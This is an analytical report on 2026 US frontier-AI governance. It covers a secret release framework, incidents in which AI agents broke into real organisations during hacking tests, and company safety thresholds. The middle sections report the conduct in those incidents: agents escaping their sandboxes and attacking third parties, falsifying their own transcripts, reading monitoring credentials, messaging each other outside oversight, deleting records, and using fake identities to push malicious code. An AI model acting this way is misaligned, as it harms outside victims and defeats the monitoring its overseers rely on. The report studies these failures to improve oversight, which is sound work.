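By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish it. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier*, an article from the Center for American Progress, the public therefore can't check details such as the standards a model must meet and who gets early access. The think tank worries that a president could use his discretion over these decisions to favour political allies or a company in which his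 family had invested.

Publishing a list of the framework's hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and it might reveal what the government fears most. That is a reason to classify the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, the deadlines or the kinds of evidence that count. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that whatever triggers a review, officials should also consider tests of dangerous abilities, changes made after training and whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

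Whether a model's weights are open matters because the framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on developers' cooperation. The result is still awkward, because the strictest American intervention so far applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic could withdraw in an evening, while the framework doesn't cover open models such as Kimi K3, which no developer can recall once people have downloaded them.

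### Whether this amounts to licensing

Strictly defined, licensing means approval before release, and the United States had no such system for AI models that summer. Lutnick's letter did require a licence, but only for foreign users and only after Anthropic had released the models. OpenAI agreed to a request, and the June order explicitly disclaims licensing.

Critics argue that companies could not safely refuse the government's requests. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps together do, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials' own statements support this view. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's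 voluntary path.

The arrangement also lacks the features that make licensing bearable for companies. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, expect a decision by some date and challenge a refusal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post written on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argues that nobody knew the requirements and that the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the effect on developers of the most capable models, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it was.

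The secrecy makes it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history made it hard to distinguish a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The request to OpenAI is evidence of a real security concern, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes.

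Many of the order's critics still want the government to be able to stop a release. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe models under a clear and fair law.

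The case for letting officials act within hours is that a serious jailbreak could do damage quickly. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, attackers could have used it to write exploits over a weekend and kept the exploits after Anthropic fixed the flaw, while a normal rule would have taken months to write. Lutnick's letter needed no sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which is troubling as a general practice but useful in an emergency. It is also easier to undo a mistaken pause of a hosted model than a mistaken release.

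This argument justifies a short pause on incomplete evidence, but it weakens as officials get more time to examine the evidence and explain themselves. By the first weekend, Anthropic's engineers were in Washington and the government could have tested Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws, officials could have let Fable 5 return within days while Anthropic finished the new filter, or explained what other danger they had seen. They kept it off the market until the end of the month without publicly doing either.

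## What the 2026 break-ins during safety tests showed about monitoring and reporting

The filters in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 applied to the version that Anthropic sold to the public. Developers switch such filters off when they test how well a model can hack, to see what it could do without them. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations during these tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, and some of the testers did not find out about the break-ins for months.

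### What the models did

In a typical test, a model has to break into a network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The exercise looks harmless because the network is simulated.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. The agents were trying to get a passing score when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

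Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more cases, all involving tests from Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

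Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, as Willison notes.

Britain's AISI, by contrast, had given its models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

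### How long discovery took

| Case | Break-in or attempt | Discovery | Victims told | Public told | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 12–16 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6–8 months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Up to 3 days |

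OpenAI's monitoring was worse than the nine days suggest. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, not knowing that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning in late May, about eight weeks before they made the connection.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found the three cases by the next day. The evidence had been in its files for up to about three months.

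Anthropic found the cases on a Friday and contacted the victims on Monday. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. A company can't replace stolen credentials if it doesn't know they were taken, so waiting over the weekend left the victims exposed for longer.

### Why the first search missed a case

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them belonged to the three cases. The company wanted to publish quickly and relied on AI agents for the search. Anthropic explained in September that this approach had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

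Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

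The larger search is much stronger evidence than the first because it did not assume which tests were connected. It still relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years, so some automation is unavoidable. A company can check the automation by planting known bad transcripts and counting how many it finds. The four known cases served as a small test of this kind.

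### Recording, reviewing and stopping

Monitoring works only if a system records what a model does, somebody reviews the record in time, and that person has the authority to stop the run.

Recording mostly worked, so the testers could reconstruct events. But OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and outside investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Testers therefore need to keep their logs and alarms where the model can't reach them.

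Anthropic's main failure was in how it reviewed test runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four cases involved seven runs. If reviewers had checked a random 1% of all runs and recognised every break-in they saw, they would have had about a 7% chance of catching at least one of the seven, or about 52% with a 10% sample. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare and serious faults, though it is a reasonable way to measure common ones.

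Irregular also lacked this review. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic confirmed before the tests that the machines were offline, and neither watched the logs live. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. They shared responsibility for checking, so each could believe the arrangement was safe without having tested it. In a statement published in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular argued that the discoveries show the need for rigorous testing and promised a white paper.

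OpenAI had timely alerts but didn't stop the tests. According to its technical report, it received an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using an internal server to leave one another messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

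The advice on 27 June was easier to defend then than it is now, because the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. But in late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know how significant those messages were. A rule could have compensated for that gap in knowledge by requiring a run to stop for review by a named person whenever a supposedly isolated agent contacted the internet or another agent. A false alarm would only delay the test.

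AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no system built to monitor the test itself. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that in Anthropic's January case, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times. It then got onto the internet, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its token allowance.

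Testers who turned off the filters could still have monitored for a model leaving the simulation. A classifier that does this while ignoring attacks on the simulated target would hardly affect the test score. Anthropic now uses one that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the machines are isolated, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor runs live.

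These changes have drawbacks. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside groups while it wrote the rules, which delayed evidence needed for release decisions. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Human attackers have internet access, so offline tests may underestimate what a model could help them do.

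### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The company was cautiously optimistic that tighter controls and continued safety training could solve the problem, partly because its newest model had stopped on its own.

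By 9 September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developer did not intend and would not accept. It found that Claude was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task and tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real.

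The newest model's decision to stop its attack, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most reruns. The September account adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post did not mention.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the real fault lay with Irregular, the shared supplier. Anthropic still believes that none of its cases would have happened if the tests had been offline. But OpenAI and AISI had similar trouble in environments they ran themselves, so replacing or correcting Irregular would not have been enough. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The supplier's test setup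 and the models' behavior could both have contributed, but blaming only the setup would have led Anthropic to fix the network and leave the models unchanged.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a harsher assessment of itself within six weeks, but the episode still shows two weaknesses of self-investigation. Anthropic based its first explanation largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and later said it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence. The first explanation was also more favourable to the company, and it came out when public attention was high. A developer can avoid much of this by publishing the facts immediately and not settling on a cause until it has tested alternative explanations.

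Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated.

### What METR could examine

METR has investigated the OpenAI case and is investigating Anthropic's. It sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

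Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive.

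OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out both the May warnings and the company's response. The investigators could therefore explain why the agents attacked but not why people failed to stop them, which matters more for monitoring. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they admit that they made some editorial choices partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

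METR's broader terms with Anthropic let it see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had published no findings by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research is advancing is separate from this work.

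Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The company removed nothing, but readers have to take more on trust when the subject of a review could have blocked it.

METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it was preparing files for an outsider, which suggests that an inquiry can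 help even before it produces findings.

### What the monitoring of customers caught

Anthropic monitored its customers more closely than it monitored its own tests. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and work on weapons.

One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, used Claude at every stage of attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic also disrupted several groups that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one attack, they used a single stolen login to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in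 about three hours.

Anthropic rarely discloses how long an operation had been running before the company noticed it. The closest figure is about three weeks, which is how long one attacker used an access key stolen from a legitimate customer. That is much longer than three hours, but it doesn't directly measure how long Anthropic took to notice, and the customer may have noticed the theft first.

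Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like. They also can't show how much misuse the company missed, or whether the people it banned moved to another model. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. This may be because of those models' safeguards, because few people have access to Mythos, or because attackers using these models hid better.

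Reports would be more useful if they gave the median time from first misuse to detection and from detection to a ban. They could also give the share of cases that victims or police found first. If outsiders found half the cases first, the company's own detection would be missing a lot of misuse. None of these figures would help an attacker much.

### What aviation learned from a near miss

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's pilots.

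Two years later the United States had such a system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names and passes on warnings of urgent hazards. The aviation regulator had first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Under the NASA system, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

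The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many crashes it prevented, because better training and equipment, including alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, also made flying safer. Because the reports are voluntary, they also can't show how often a mistake happens. The argument for the scheme is based on accidents like TWA's, where the missing information was simple and somebody already had it.

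Anthropic's January break-in resembles United's near miss. The model got out by the same route as a different Claude model in one of the later cases. If Anthropic had noticed the break-in in January and told Irregular, the supplier could have closed that route and checked the tests it ran for other developers. That might have prevented the break-ins at Anthropic from April onwards and at Google in May, though the other tests may have had different faults.

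OpenAI's disclosure in July shows the benefit more directly, since Anthropic credits it with prompting the search. METR also scanned its own tests and reported no evidence so far that agents had hacked anyone (METR, 2026). But voluntary reporting leaves gaps. In September outside researchers found about 18,000 messages that AI agents had left on an obscure German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security breach.

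### The objections to reporting

Developers worry that detailed reports will reveal trade secrets. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and made them paraphrase the rest. They could still explain what had happened, so developers can protect secrets and still share lessons. But other researchers can't check the interpretation against the original text. Giving a few outside investigators the full record is a reasonable compromise.

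Attackers might also learn from reports. This is a serious concern for technical details, but less so for the lessons that matter most to other testers, such as checking that a test machine is offline. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about its flaws and helped check the repairs. Others who report flaws can do the same and withhold the details until users have had time to install the patch.

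Too many trivial reports could make the important ones hard to find. Anthropic's large search flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every serious case it found, and a regulator that received them all would learn little. A reporting threshold based on what happened would avoid this. Rules could require developers to report any contact with a real outsider's system within days and to summarise failed escapes every few months. Failed escapes are still worth reporting because the aviation industry found many of its warnings in near misses.

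Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A developer that reports a break-in admits that its software entered somebody else's computers, whereas a pilot who reports flying at the wrong height has usually hurt nobody. Disclosure also attracts political attention. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) thanked the company for sharing its preliminary findings, then cited the case as evidence that testing models with reduced safeguards is risky. Meta would not have received the letter if it had kept quiet. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as very brief and vague, as one would expect from a company that sees more risk than benefit in explaining itself.

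A legal duty to report, such as California's, makes silence riskier for developers but doesn't remove their incentive to say as little as possible. American aviation law addresses this problem by barring courts from admitting the accident investigation board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit, though victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could waive regulatory penalties for developers that report promptly and tell the victims at once. It should not cover a developer that ignored its own alarms or stayed silent until outsiders found the break-in.

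## Company safety thresholds and the proposals for a shared limit on pace

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide during an incident whether to continue the company's hacking tests, and they let them run. Most leading developers have tried to settle such questions in advance with safety frameworks, published rules that define which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all developers would share.

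### How a framework works

The evaluator METR introduced the idea of company safety thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such frameworks as of December 2025.

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons follow the usual steps. A model reaches the capability threshold called High when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Developers test for this by comparing the model's answers with those of experts, or by comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches a second threshold, Critical, when it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model during development.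 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of possible harm behind each threshold.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax a safety requirement if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly says it is doing so.

People still have to judge what help is "meaningful", how hard to push the model in testing and when a risk is "sufficiently" small.

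| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, as of December 2025 | 3.0, as of December 2025 |
| Main areas | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Main commitment | Published reports on overall risk, with a roadmap of non-binding safety goals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards when a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" |
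| Conditions for halting development | Pause commitment dropped in 2026 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold's effect depends on its baseline as well as its wording. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons with what tools available in 2021 could provide, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as rival models improve. Meta considers marginal risk, or what a model would "uniquely enable", so a dangerous ability could stop counting once a competitor offers it.

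### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training temporarily if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. The company removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, early in 2026. Firstpost reports that it blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now believes some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a cautious company that falls behind loses its influence over safety. The company therefore turned some safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

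OpenAI's exception lets the company lower its safety standards in response to a less careful rival. Anthropic's promise commits it to match a more careful rival's standards if the costs are similar, but Anthropic judges for itself whether they are, and the promise has no effect if no rival is more careful.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has an appendix on competitors and a section on outside review of the company's risk reports. According to Anthropic's change log, since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

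Openly dropping a promise is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. But the old rule set a specific point at which employees and outsiders could ask why training was still going on. They can learn more about the danger from a risk report, though it doesn't commit the company to stop at any level of risk.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

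Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

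The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without new research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The low score for analysis is easier to understand, since nobody yet knows how to estimate many of these risks well. Even so, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

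Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who could veto a release. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why.

The scores measure written policies, which a company can ignore. A company can also take precautions it never promised, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the benchmark they used. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because it applies to an earlier version of the company's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

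The figures are most useful for comparing companies. If one company has adopted a practice, its rivals can't easily claim that it is impossible.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This ability is dangerous because it leaves less time to notice and fix every other problem.

METR had already raised doubts in May about how Anthropic judged its progress towards the threshold. It reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

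In August, Anthropic published a new risk report that described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

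The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it misled readers because no measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR based its own estimate on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark scale at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

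Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This can be consistent with work going about twice as fast overall, if AI made 55% of it 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Self-reports are still weak evidence, for the reasons METR gave in May.

The 1.9 figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If only the speedup due to AI counts, and AI caused slightly more than half of the total speedup, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.45 times the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra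 went further and said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that a model would help novices make such weapons. In August 2026 it could not rule out that AI had doubled the pace of its research, yet it told the public that this had not happened. A threshold meant as an early warning ought to have the lower standard of proof, so that the company treats it as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

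### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and could describe which important evidence was missing.

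Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster.

That is a good reason to hide research methods, but a weaker reason to hide measurements of how fast the models are improving, which give a competitor much less to copy. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, whether the acceleration will continue, but they can at least see that METR published a conclusion Anthropic had reason to dislike.

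### What the declaration changed

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, five days after METR's report, in an amended filing for its stock market launch. In an earlier amendment, the company had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic concluded in its 9 November safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company based its declaration on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. The risk of legal action for misleading investors may also have encouraged it to be candid.

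The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because the company had already removed its commitment to pause and kept only duties to assess and report. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

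Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. At that pace, a 14-day wait takes up a quarter to a half of the time between models. A 60-to-90-day wait would last at least as long as that interval, so a new model could do little to help build the next one.

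The delay to pretraining was also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic told investors in its securities filing that its call for an industry slowdown did not describe its own development or release schedule.

### Why a company may not pause alone

In an example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If only one continues, it gains 3 points in extra business and the other loses 3. Each company that continues also adds to a shared danger, which lowers both companies' scores by 2 points.

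| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 1 |
| A continues | A: 1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B pauses, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −4 by continuing and −5 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both continue and get −4, although they would each get 0 if both paused.

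A joint rule changes the result if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. With a penalty of 2 points for continuing, A would get −1 by continuing alone, so pausing becomes the better choice. Pausing is also better if B breaks the rule, since A would get −6 by continuing and −5 by pausing. But if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the expected penalty falls to 1, which only cancels the gain from cheating. The rule then needs a higher penalty or better inspection.

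Whether a company pauses also depends on how dangerous it believes its work is. If A put the danger to itself from its own work at 4 points instead of 2, it would expect to do better by pausing, even without a rule. Two companies in the same market can therefore behave differently because they disagree about the risk.

Real companies can also pause briefly without losing everything. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after faulty network filters let one of them reach the internet during training. It resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead. These pauses show that the table exaggerates the problem for short delays, though OpenAI still complained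 of a real competitive disadvantage.

The rule also has to cover the rivals that matter. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, which Mathur puts at 6 to 12 months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this would ever result in a slowdown. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, companies will always have a reason not to slow down. Some ways of widening the lead, such as having AI improve AI, also increase the danger that a slowdown is supposed to reduce.

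A government that wants a joint rule could answer Qian's question in advance by stating how large a lead it considers sufficient and how it will measure that lead.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits in stages

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested an agreed cap on the growth of the most powerful AI in May 2023. They returned to the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first limit, these safeguards would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

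Their preferred measure, used alongside other tests, is perplexity. It comes from a proposal that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November. A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually appear in text it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

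Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave the text's first token before seeing it. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The average of their negative logarithms is 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. This is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between about two and a half equally likely options. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 would have an average of 0.71 and a perplexity of about 2.0.

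That average is the log-perplexity. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss when the model has finished only the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's figures, measured on its internal code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
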